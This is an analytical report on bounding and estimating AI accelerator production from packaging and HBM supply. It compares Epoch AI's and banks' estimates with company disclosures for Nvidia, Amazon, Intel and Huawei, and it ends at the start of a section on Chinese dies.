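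The limit on production averages about 7.4 million accelerators, which is below even the lower of the two central values, 8 million. A simpler case shows why. Suppose two inputs each independently allow either 7 or 9 million accelerators, with equal probability. Each averages 8 million, but production can reach 9 million only if both inputs allow it, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time the limit is 7 million, so the average is 7.5 million.

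Engineers have the same problem in other fields. *Gate--Level Statistical Timing Analysis* (2024) gives the distribution of the larger of two normal quantities, and reversing the signs gives the smaller. *Analysis and Optimal Targets Setup of a Multihead Weighing Machine* (2015) has exact formulas for the mean and variance of the smallest of any number of normal quantities, including correlated ones. For two bounds with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$, the mean of the minimum is

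$$E[\min] = \mu_1 \Phi(\delta) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\delta) - \theta\,\varphi(\delta)$$

$$\theta = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\theta}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.7 million and $\rho$ is zero, so $\theta$ is 2.08 and $\delta$ is 0.24. The mean is then 8 × 0.595 + 8.5 × 0.405 − 2.08 × 0.388, or 7.4 million.

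$\Phi(\delta)$ is also the probability that the first bound is the lower one, so packaging has about a 60% chance of being the binding input and memory about 40%. Real figures can be just as inconclusive. Epoch AI's shares for 2025, 87% for CoWoS and 90% for HBM, are too close to establish which input was scarcer that year.

The average drops this far only when the bounds are close together. If the memory bound were 12 million accelerators, still with a 20% standard deviation, the mean of the minimum would be 7.9 million.

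### Why the average makes a bad ceiling

The 7.4 million figure is a reasonable estimate of how many accelerators the inputs probably allowed. As a ceiling, it would be too low about half the time. In those cases, a maker that used every available input and declared its output honestly would appear to be cheating.

| Possible ceiling | Accelerators | Chance that the true limit is higher |
|---|---|---|
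| Mean of the minimum | 7.4 million | 51% |
| Lower central value | 8.0 million | 31% |
| 95th percentile of the minimum | 9.2 million | 5% |
| 99th percentile of the minimum | 10.0 million | 1% |

A defensible ceiling has to be a high percentile, and which one depends on how many false accusations the inspectors can tolerate. A higher percentile produces fewer false accusations but leaves more room for undeclared production. A maker who declares 7.4 million accelerators could hide another 1.8 million if the ceiling is set at the 95th percentile, or 2.6 million if it is set at the 99th.

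An analyst can set a ceiling without calculating the distribution of the minimum. They find the 95th percentile of each bound separately, which is 10.0 million for packaging and 11.3 million for memory, and use the lower one. If the errors are independent, this ceiling is looser than necessary, because the true limit exceeds 10.0 million only 1% of the time. But however the errors are related, the chance that the true limit exceeds 10.0 million is at most 5%, because the packaging bound would have to exceed it too.

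### Epoch AI's simulation

Formulas like these become impractical when an estimate has dozens of uncertain inputs. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation instead, which repeats the whole calculation many times with randomly chosen values:

1. Each uncertain quantity, such as a wafer price, a yield or a manufacturing lag, gets a triangular distribution. The analyst chooses a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and the probability rises in a straight line to the most likely value and falls in a straight line after it.
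2. The program draws one value for every quantity, independently of the others.
3. It calculates the wafers, packaging and memory that the accelerators must have used, and divides them by the supply in the same draw.
4. After many draws, Epoch AI reports the median share and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Its quarterly dataset uses 10,000 draws.

A million B300s would use 12.0% of the supply in a draw with 15 packages per wafer, an 88% yield and 630,000 wafers of capacity. In a draw with 16 packages per wafer, a 92% yield and 660,000 wafers, they would use 10.3%.

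The corners of a triangular distribution lie outside its 5th and 95th percentiles. Epoch AI gives $16,000 and $19,000 as those percentiles for the price of a 5 nm wafer, so a symmetrical triangle needs corners at about $15,300 and $19,700. Putting the corners at $16,000 and $19,000 would give a 90% range of only about $16,500 to $18,500, which is almost a third too narrow.

A 90% interval also assumes that the model is right. Epoch AI's two calculations for 2025 use different lags and assumptions about unfinished chips. One compares demand with $31.6 billion of HBM and puts the designers' share of CoWoS above 90%, while the other uses about $35 billion and puts the share at 87%. Running more simulation draws would not narrow that difference, because it comes from choices made before the simulation starts. New evidence can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volume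 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million when it switched to a total that Amazon had disclosed.

### When the errors are related

Many of the errors in these estimates have common causes, although it is convenient to draw them independently. The table repeats the packaging and memory example with different correlations, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

| Correlation | Mean of the minimum | 95th percentile |
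|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 million | 9.2 million |
| 0.5 | 7.6 million | 9.7 million |
| 1 | 8.0 million | 10.0 million |

If packaging capacity turns out to be enough for 10 million accelerators and the errors in the inputs are independent, memory supply will probably still limit production to a smaller number. If the errors are positively correlated, memory supply will be enough for more accelerators too. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence therefore sets the ceiling too low, by up to 0.7 million accelerators in this example.

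Packaging yield is one shared source of error, because it enters every bound. If the analyst assumes 90% and the true yield is 80%, the packaging, memory and logic bounds are all 12.5% too high, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Inputs can also share a source. Nenni's post contains both the capacity series that Epoch AI uses and the customer shares that Epoch AI uses to check some of its results. In early January, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) gave the same capacity ranges and main customer shares as Nenni's post, attributed only to "industry insights". An analyst who treated the two articles as separate confirmation would almost certainly be counting one estimate twice.

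Averaging estimates helps much less when they are related. If $n$ estimates each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The average of four independent estimates, each with a 10% error, has a 5% error. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a 7.9% error, and if all four are copies of the same estimate, the error is still 10%.

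Agreement between related sources can also make a range too narrow. Epoch AI uses 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. The Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, as relayed by TrendForce, gave the same range as Nenni for 2024 but forecast 80,000 a month for 2025. SemiMedia cites a separate TrendForce forecast of 75,000 to 80,000. If capacity rose steadily to 80,000, TSMC could have processed about 705,000 wafers over the year, more than the 690,000 at the top of Epoch AI's range. A ceiling based on 690,000, though meant to be strict, would then have been too low.

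### What the residual could be

The residual is the part of the estimated supply that the four tracked designers did not use. For 2025 it was about 84,000 CoWoS wafers and $3.5 billion of HBM. Epoch AI lists several things it could contain:

- **Untracked designers.** The forecast shares in Nenni's post give 6% of CoWoS demand to Intel, the programmable-chip maker Xilinx, and unnamed customers. That would be nearly half of the 13% residual.
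- **Idle capacity.** TSMC was adding packaging lines quickly, and new lines may not have been full.
- **Stock.** Partners such as Broadcom may hold memory that the model doesn't include, and other buyers may stockpile it, as Chinese companies did in late 2024.
- **Model error.** If Epoch AI has underestimated the designers' demand, accelerators that it should have counted appear in the residual instead.

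The last possibility is serious because the residual is a small difference between two large numbers. If the errors in the HBM supply of $35 billion and the designers' demand of $31.5 billion are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5%, the standard deviation of the difference is about $2.4 billion, or two-thirds of the $3.5 billion residual.

Epoch AI's probabilities that demand exceeded supply in 2025, about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM, are the shares of simulations in which the model's estimates are inconsistent with each other. If the errors in the HBM residual (supply minus demand) are roughly normal, a 5% chance of a negative value implies a 90% interval from about zero to $7 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for between zero and 1.6 million B300s. Some HBM was probably left over, but the estimate is far too imprecise to show how many undeclared accelerators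 it could have equipped.

The CoWoS residual is more reliable, assuming the capacity range is right. If the demand estimates share errors, both probabilities would be higher, because errors cancel too often when the estimates are drawn independently.

Quarterly estimates are less reliable than annual ones, mainly because a timing error moves demand from one quarter to the next without changing the annual total. In the first quarter of 2025, TSMC had capacity for about 125,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the designers used 99% of that capacity, and 83% of the second quarter's. If 10,000 of the wafers assigned to the first quarter belonged to the second, the shares would become 91% and 90%, and the estimates would no longer show an acute shortage that eased in the second quarter.

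The HBM share for the last quarter of 2025 has the same weakness. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 70% of the HBM in its year-end raw materials during the fourth quarter and 30% during the third. An even split would move about $0.3 billion of purchases to the third quarter and lower the fourth-quarter share from 97% to between 94% and 95%.

A quarterly residual of zero can mean that the designers used all of the supply, but Epoch AI warns that it can also mean that estimated demand exceeded estimated supply.

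### Does high utilisation confirm the unit counts?

The comparison with supply is only a limited cross-check on Epoch AI's unit counts, which come from revenue and prices. For a single product, the share of CoWoS capacity used is

$$u = \frac{R_a}{c_a\, p\, q\, C}$$

where $R_a$ is the revenue from the accelerator, $c_a$ its selling price, and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. Nobody has observed how many wafers each accelerator designer used. The result is a test of whether the revenue, prices, yields and capacity are consistent with one another.

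The model fails this test only if the share exceeds 100%, so a high share below that doesn't confirm the unit counts. If the designers really used 60% of the world's HBM, but the analyst assumed selling prices a third too low, the analyst would count 1.5 times the true number of accelerators and calculate a share of 90%, which looks plausible.

An upper bound on production depends only on the supply of inputs and the amount each accelerator needs, but the claim that output was close to the bound also depends on revenue and prices. If the prices are wrong, the bound still holds but may be much looser than it appears.

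Some inputs also affect both sides of the comparison, which weakens the test further. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost, which includes memory. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, including $2,880 for 192 GB of HBM at $15 per gigabyte. If the assumed memory price were 10% too high, the estimated price of a TPU would be nearly 6% too high and the estimated number of TPUs about 5% too low. The estimated spending on memory for TPUs would therefore be only 4% too high, so much of the error would disappear from the comparison.

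Public disclosures have also shaped the model. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its Nvidia calculation, the number of H100s and H200s rose above the total that Nvidia seemed to have disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. This adjustment was a sensible use of good evidence, but the model's later agreement with that disclosure is partly a result of it.

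Epoch AI judges the missing designers to be small partly because of its analysis of HBM and CoWoS, so it would be similarly circular to use that judgement to argue that the residual must be idle capacity.

### The comparison with JP Morgan

Estimates that start from packaging instead of revenue are a better test. JP Morgan's analysts seem to work in this direction. In 2023, according to TrendForce, they gave Nvidia 60% of CoWoS demand and expected TSMC to produce 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s. A bank note from January 2026, summarised by iTiger, allocates 700,000 CoWoS wafers to Nvidia for the year. Epoch AI compares the bank's wafer estimates with its own:

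| Customer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Difference from JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 3% lower |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 9% higher |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 6% higher |
| Google (Epoch AI) or Broadcom (JP Morgan), 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 27% lower |
| Google (Epoch AI) or Broadcom (JP Morgan), 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 16% lower |

The revenue method's estimates for Nvidia and AMD agree well with JP Morgan's, which is probably the best evidence that the method gives roughly the right wafer demand. This evidence isn't conclusive, because JP Morgan's method isn't public. A bank that also forecasts Nvidia's revenue may well adjust its wafer estimates to fit that forecast, in which case the two methods are less independent than they look. Even the 3% gap for Nvidia is 5,000 wafers, enough for about 136,000 H100s.

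The gap for Broadcom is harder to explain. JP Morgan's figure could include Broadcom's work for Meta. Epoch AI notes that Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, compared with an estimated $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. At the same number of wafers per dollar, Meta would account for about 7,000 wafers, little more than a third of the 19,000-wafer gap. Meta may account for none of the gap, since its early accelerators didn't need an interposer.

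That leaves at least 12,000 wafers. JP Morgan may have included other Broadcom products or estimated too high, or Epoch AI may have undercounted TPUs. If all 70,000 wafers were for TPUs, with the same mix of products, Google's 2024 volume would be 37% above Epoch AI's estimate.

Other comparisons for 2025 agree more closely with Epoch AI's estimates, but they aren't conclusive. Global Semi Research estimates 80,000 wafers for Google, almost the same as Epoch AI's 81,000. Epoch AI also says its 13% share for Google matches SemiWiki's figure, but the 13% in Nenni's SemiWiki post is for Broadcom. If some of Broadcom's wafers were for other customers, the post implies a smaller share for Google than Epoch AI's. JP Morgan's numbers suggest a larger one.

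## How close have estimates of US-designed accelerators come?

Nvidia has disclosed shipments of 4 million Hopper packages and 3 million Blackwell packages by October 2025, excluding China, and Amazon has disclosed a total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates came within about 15% of both Nvidia totals. Its first estimate for Trainium2, which relied on evidence from data centres, was almost 80% too high, while a packaging-based forecast from the investment bank Morgan Stanley was close. Forecasts for single quarters and for server racks were less accurate, and companies have published few numbers to check them against.

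### Counting H100s in 2023

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* attributed the number to insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC, and said Nvidia declined to comment. Other outlets changed what the number meant. AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) presented it as Nvidia's own expectation, and noted that it might or might not include the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* described it as the number of H100s TSMC would deliver to Nvidia, some of which would have reached customers only in 2024.

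The figure of 550,000 H100s was probably too low on any of these readings. At Epoch AI's average 2023 price of about $30,700, that many would have brought in $17 billion, only 43% of Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2024. Sales of the A100, the H100's predecessor, were declining by September 2023. If H100s brought in 60% of the revenue, Nvidia sold about 760,000. Nvidia's Hopper total doesn't separate 2023 from later years, so it can't show whether the figure was too low.

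Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that 900 tons of H100s shipped in the second quarter of 2023. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*, converts this to 300,000 units, or 3 kg each. At 2.5 kg each, the same weight would be 360,000 units.

Omdia's analysts Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis estimated in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* that Nvidia shipped nearly half a million H100s and A100s combined in the third quarter. They compared this with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion. If about 82% of that revenue came from compute, as it did over the whole fiscal year, half a million GPUs would have sold for an average of $23,800 each. That is between the prices of an A100 and an H100, so the count is plausible.

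Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* leaves out of its headline the A100s included in that half million. The article lists Omdia's figures for H100 purchases by six customers: 150,000 each for Meta and Microsoft, and 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. These add up to 500,000 before counting any A100s or other customers, so they presumably cover more than one quarter.

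TechInsights gave a much larger estimate of 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. LongPort, an investment site, reports that TechInsights put revenue from them at $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 each. Even an A100 cost at least $10,000, so the count must include many cheaper cards. It doesn't contradict the Financial Times figure, but treating it as a count of H100s would overstate their number several times over.

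TechInsights also estimated that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*. That many would have cost $5.4 billion to $6.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices for the main TPUs of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom $7 billion to $7.5 billion in 2024, so the TechInsights estimate looks high unless Google's spending grew slowly between the two years. Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes.

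In July 2023, Patel and colleagues started from packaging and memory to forecast more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. SemiAnalysis' later forecast, *Nvidia's Ramp*, also used customers' spending plans, data-centre power and information from server makers.

Nvidia clearly passed 400,000 H100s and H200s a quarter in 2024. Its compute revenue for the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwells and 13% for H20s, then dividing by Epoch AI's average price of $28,200, gives about 2.8 million chips, or nearly 700,000 a quarter. An inspector who treated 400,000 as the maximum would have rejected over 40% of them.

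Such comparisons are harder when the figures cover different products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* reported a plan for up to 2 million H100s that year. The plan could have been about right for the H100 alone, because the 2.8 million figure also includes the H200, which one analyst expected to make up most Hopper sales from the middle of 2024. Tom's Hardware also estimated that 2 million H100s would need nearly 31,000 logic wafers, which assumes that all 65 dies on each wafer work. At 43 usable dies per wafer, Nvidia would need about 46,500 wafers.

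### Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's totals

Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025. The Hopper count is about 8% above Nvidia's total, and the Blackwell count is 15% below. These errors mostly cancel, so the combined count of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million.

Huang may have rounded 4.3 million Hoppers down to 4 million, but rounding can't explain why his figure for Blackwell was 6 million dies while Epoch AI's count was 5.1 million.

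The gap may come partly from how revenue is divided between the two generations. The extra 300,000 Hoppers account for about $8.5 billion, which would buy 230,000 Blackwells at about $37,000 each and close half the gap. Prices could explain the rest. Epoch AI uses GB200 and GB300 prices, but standalone B200s cost less and B100s less still, so the same revenue would mean more packages.

Huang's $100 billion revenue figure for Hopper is also puzzling, because Epoch AI's allocation gives about $126 billion. Huang's revenue figure and his total of 4 million Hoppers imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, $126 billion would mean 5 million Hoppers, too many to round to 4 million. At about $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's unit total, so the 15% Blackwell gap, which it left unresolved, is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

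### Blackwell's first two quarters

Morgan Stanley cut its forecasts repeatedly as Blackwell's launch approached. In August 2024, it expected about 620,000 Blackwells in the second half of the year, mainly from October to December, according to LongPort. The next month it forecast 450,000 for the fourth quarter, even though a design fault had lowered yields (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4*). By 8 October, after checking with companies that test GPUs, the bank expected only 250,000 to 300,000 (summarised in Newsquawk's *Morgan Stanley constructive on Nvidia (NVDA)* (2024)).

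Nvidia's $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 is the best check on the bank's forecasts. At Epoch AI's GB200 prices, it corresponds to 260,000 to 330,000 packages. This suggests the October forecast was about right and the September one was about 50% too high, probably because the bank underestimated the yield problem. The comparison is approximate because the bank forecast production for October to December, while the revenue covers sales from November to January.

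The September forecast was much more accurate on revenue than on units. It projected just over $10 billion in revenue from 450,000 Blackwells, or about $22,000 each, far below the actual price. Two months later, the bank's analyst Joseph Moore predicted only $5 billion to $6 billion for the January quarter, according to Moomoo, a trading platform. Nvidia had promised "several billion dollars" in August, according to Data Center Dynamics.

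Morgan Stanley's October note forecast 750,000 to 800,000 Blackwells for the first quarter of 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's revenue figures by a price of $37,000 gives Nvidia sales of about 670,000 in the quarter to April. The note also forecast 1.5 million Hoppers, including H20s, for the last quarter of 2024, but a similar calculation gives sales of only about 1 million in the quarter to January. Some of the difference may be H20s that Nvidia had made but could no longer sell after April 2025.

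A much larger error came from confusing orders with shipments. After Huang's March 2025 speech, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million Blackwells to the four largest US cloud companies. Even if Huang meant dies, that would be 1.8 million packages, worth at least $59 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue through January was about $11 billion, so most of the 3.6 million must have been orders.

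### Why rack forecasts kept changing

In 2024, Morgan Stanley forecast 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 servers a year, according to LongPort's *Morgan Stanley*. The forecast included racks with 36 packages and racks with 72, so the total could have been from 2.2 million to 5 million packages a year.

Analysts quoted by DigiTimes cut their 2025 forecast for the NVL72 from 50,000–80,000 racks to 25,000–35,000 (3DTested, *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*). Ming-Chi Kuo also forecast 25,000–35,000 in January 2025 (Wallstreetcn, *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi*, 2025), so the two forecasts may not be independent. HSBC cut its forecast from 35,000 to 30,000 (Saleem, *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200*). In February, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast from 30,000–35,000 to 20,000–25,000 (GuruFocus, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Faces GB200 Shipment Downgrade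 Amid Cloud Computing Cycle Concerns*, 2025).

Many of the problems arose after packaging. TipRanks' *‘Stay Long and Strong,’ Says Morgan Stanley About Nvidia Stock* lists overheating, several rack redesigns, and shortages of cooling and power parts. None of these limits how many packages TSMC can finish. A post on SemiWiki attributes Morgan Stanley's February cut to slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending instead.

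That cut was too large. Shipments from the three main assemblers slipped from about 2,500 racks in June to 2,000 in July, according to Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025). But output reached about 5,500 in November, and the bank's December estimate for the full year was 27,300, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). The full-year total is an outside estimate, not a figure from Nvidia.

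The estimated 27,300 racks, with 72 packages each, would contain just under 2 million Blackwells, but Nvidia had shipped 3 million by October. If the rack estimate is right, at least a million were in other kinds of server or waiting for assembly, and an inspector who multiplied racks by 72 would have missed them. The gap also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's view that the NVL72 is by far the most popular form of Blackwell.

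### JP Morgan's forecasts for Blackwell and Rubin

JP Morgan forecast that Nvidia would ship 5.2 million Blackwells in 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025*. Huang disclosed in October that Nvidia had shipped 6 million dies, or 3 million Blackwells, so meeting the forecast would have required at least 2.2 million more in about two months. Reading the forecast as a count of dies doesn't make it fit the disclosure either, because 6 million dies had already shipped.

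JP Morgan may have been forecasting packaging instead of shipments. Nvidia's estimated 377,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025 would have been enough for 5.4 million Blackwells at a 90% yield, which is close to the bank's number. But some of those wafers were used for Hoppers, and many of the chips packaged in late 2025 didn't reach customers until 2026.

For 2026, JP Morgan expected 5.7 million Rubins and 1.8 million Blackwells. Rubin then fell behind schedule. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays* (2026), published in April, raised Blackwell's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments from 61% to 71%. Nvidia reported nearly $20 billion in Vera Rubin revenue for the quarter to October 2026. Even if each Rubin sold for about $40,000, the price of a Blackwell, that is at most 500,000 Rubins, so Nvidia could not have reached 5.7 million for the year.

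### Trainium2: data centres against packaging

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which accompanied Epoch AI's first published estimate, put the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed by the end of 2025 at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon published a total of just over 1.4 million, well below that range.

They started with two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. They used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that the campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2s, then assumed that this was about half of the world total.

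Both steps probably made the estimate too high. Epoch AI later put the two sites at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. Correcting only the number of chips at the sites would have lowered the estimate from 2.5 million to about 2 million, while correcting only the sites' share of the total would have lowered it to about 1.8 million, so the assumed share was the larger error.

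In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year. You et al. gave the forecast as 1.1 million to 1.4 million, but thought it looked too low compared with the data-centre evidence. Epoch AI now assigns about 300,000 of Amazon's chips to 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025.

Packaging figures have an advantage over counts from satellite images because they include every Trainium2, not just those at sites analysts have found. Even so, some of the close agreement must be luck, since the bank made its forecast before most of the chips existed, and packaging happens months before delivery. The split of Amazon's total between 2024 and 2025 is also an estimate, which Epoch AI took from a SemiAnalysis chart.

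Without Amazon's total, the data-centre method remains imprecise. Epoch AI reran it with revised assumptions and got 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

### When customers don't want the chips

Intel's Gaudi accelerators are the clearest case of demand falling short. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s, worth about $3 billion, in 2025. In mid-2025 it disclosed $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory write-offs. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met the 2025 target, but Intel doesn't appear to have published how many it sold.

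The write-off suggests that Intel had bought inputs for many accelerators that it couldn't sell. The Decoder cites an estimate that an H100 costs $3,320 to make. If a Gaudi costs about the same and the whole write-off was for finished units, Intel had roughly 110,000 of them. Some of the write-off may have been for parts, in which case Intel had fewer finished units.

AMD had a milder version of the problem. Morgan Stanley reported that AMD had cut some of its 2025 CoWoS bookings because demand for the MI325X was uncertain, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From “Thermal Issues”*. An analyst who kept using the original bookings would have set AMD's packaging bound too high. The bound on world production would not change, because TSMC could allocate those wafers to another customer.

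### The estimates compared

In the table, "company" marks a comparison with a unit total that the designer disclosed. The other comparisons rely on revenue, prices or other estimates.

| Main cause of error | Estimate | When made | Type and method | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Press: 3.6 million Blackwells shipped | March 2025 | Retrospective; Huang's speech | $11bn of revenue by January 2025 |
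| Product mix or price | Epoch AI: 2.54 million Blackwells | After disclosure | Retrospective; revenue | 3 million (company) |
| Product mix or timing | JP Morgan: 5.2 million Blackwells in 2025 | 2025 | Forecast; probably packaging | 3 million by October (company) |
| Timing | JP Morgan: 5.7 million Rubins in 2026 | 2025 | Forecast; probably packaging | At most 500,000 in the quarter to October |
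| Timing | Patel and colleagues: over 400,000 H100s a quarter | July 2023 | Forecast; packaging and memory | Nearly 700,000 a quarter in 2024, with H200s |
| Yield | Morgan Stanley: 450,000 Blackwells in Q4 2024 | September 2024 | Forecast; method unclear | 260,000–330,000 |
| Small error | Morgan Stanley: 250,000–300,000 Blackwells in Q4 2024 | October 2024 | Forecast; checks with test companies | 260,000–330,000 |
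| Demand | Morgan Stanley: 20,000–25,000 Blackwell racks in 2025 | February 2025 | Forecast; customer spending | 27,300 (bank's later estimate) |
| Demand | Intel: 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025 | Late 2024 | Company sales target | $361m write-off |
| Share of known sites | You and colleagues: 2.5 million Trainium2s | January 2026 | Retrospective; data centres | 1.4 million (company) |
| Small error | Morgan Stanley: 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2s in 2025 | February 2025 | Forecast; packaging | About 1.1 million (company total, split by year) |
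| Unclear | Financial Times: 550,000 H100s in 2023 | August 2023 | Forecast; insiders | Perhaps 760,000 |

Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast is the only row that provides a good independent test of counting from inputs, because the bank started from packaging and Amazon later gave a total in the same unit. JP Morgan may have used packaging for Blackwell too, but it hasn't published its method. Nvidia has never given a quarterly count that would test the 2023 SemiAnalysis forecast.

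SemiAnalysis also claims a correct prediction about Google's TPUs, though it was about a customer's demand rather than factory output. It told clients in September 2025 that Anthropic would want at least 1 million TPUs, and writes that Anthropic and Google confirmed this in October.

### What would a packaging bound have allowed?

None of these estimates was an upper bound, but one is easy to calculate for Blackwell. Nvidia shipped the 3 million packages from roughly November 2024 to October 2025. With eight weeks between packaging and sale, the bound depends on CoWoS capacity from September 2024 to August 2025.

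Epoch AI's capacity series gives about 521,000 wafers for those twelve months. At 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, that is enough for 7.5 million Blackwells. Using the high ends of the capacity ranges and a 99% yield raises the ceiling to 8.8 million. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but they are about two and a half to three times what Nvidia shipped.

Knowing Nvidia's share of capacity would have improved the estimate a lot. SEMI Vision's forecast of 63% for 2025 lowers the central figure to 4.7 million, which is still more than 50% above the disclosed total. Some of the remaining wafers went into Hoppers, including H20s and H200s that Nvidia hadn't sold. An analyst could have done this calculation at the start of 2025, because SEMI Vision had published its capacity forecast and customer shares by then. The calculation would have correctly ruled out 10 million Blackwells, but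 it wouldn't have ruled out 4.5 million.

### Gigawatts and "hundreds of thousands"

Some of the largest announcements of 2026 are hard to check estimates against because they give power instead of the number of accelerators. In September, for example, Broadcom described more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

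An analyst converting gigawatts into accelerators needs to know which equipment the power figure covers. An H100 is rated at 700 W, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. One gigawatt would therefore supply about 710,000 H100s if it covered the whole data centre, or 1.4 million if it covered only the accelerators. Broadcom's customers will use TPUs and other custom chips, each with its own power rating, and several generations may be installed by 2028.

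In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000.

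## What can input counts establish about Chinese accelerator production?

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI accelerators, has good reason to keep its output secret, because many of its Ascend accelerators contain TSMC-made dies and foreign HBM, which US export controls bar it from buying. Estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 to 805,000. The known stocks of dies and memory are enough for roughly a million of its larger model, the 910C. Counting inputs therefore rules out an output of several million accelerators, but it doesn't rule out any of the published estimates.

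### What each 2025 figure covers

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) reports that the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI collects estimates from Bloomberg and from Bernstein, an investment research firm. The highest estimate is a total of 805,000, from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Huawei's 910B has one logic die and four HBM stacks, and its 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so each estimate implies that a certain number of dies and stacks is needed.

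| Source | Accelerators in 2025 | Logic dies in them | HBM stacks in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000, model not given | 200,000–400,000 | 0.8–1.6 million |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 | 2.4 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs | 1.05 million | 4.2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 1.46 million | 5.8 million |

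Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Bloomberg's figure leaves out the 910B, and adding Bernstein's 350,000 910Bs would bring it to 650,000. Epoch AI suggests the Commerce figure may cover only accelerators made entirely within China's own supply chain. That would exclude any with a TSMC die or Samsung memory, so 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right.

Sources disagree about the number of 910Cs. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate about twice as many as Bloomberg or Bernstein, a difference equivalent to at least 2.4 million memory stacks. Epoch AI puts the number of 910Cs at about 600,000 because it considers the SemiAnalysis work far more detailed, so its total of 800,000 does not independently confirm that work.

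McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a much lower figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators in 2025. The September 2025 analysis gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he may have mistaken the 2026 forecast for the 2025 one.

### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

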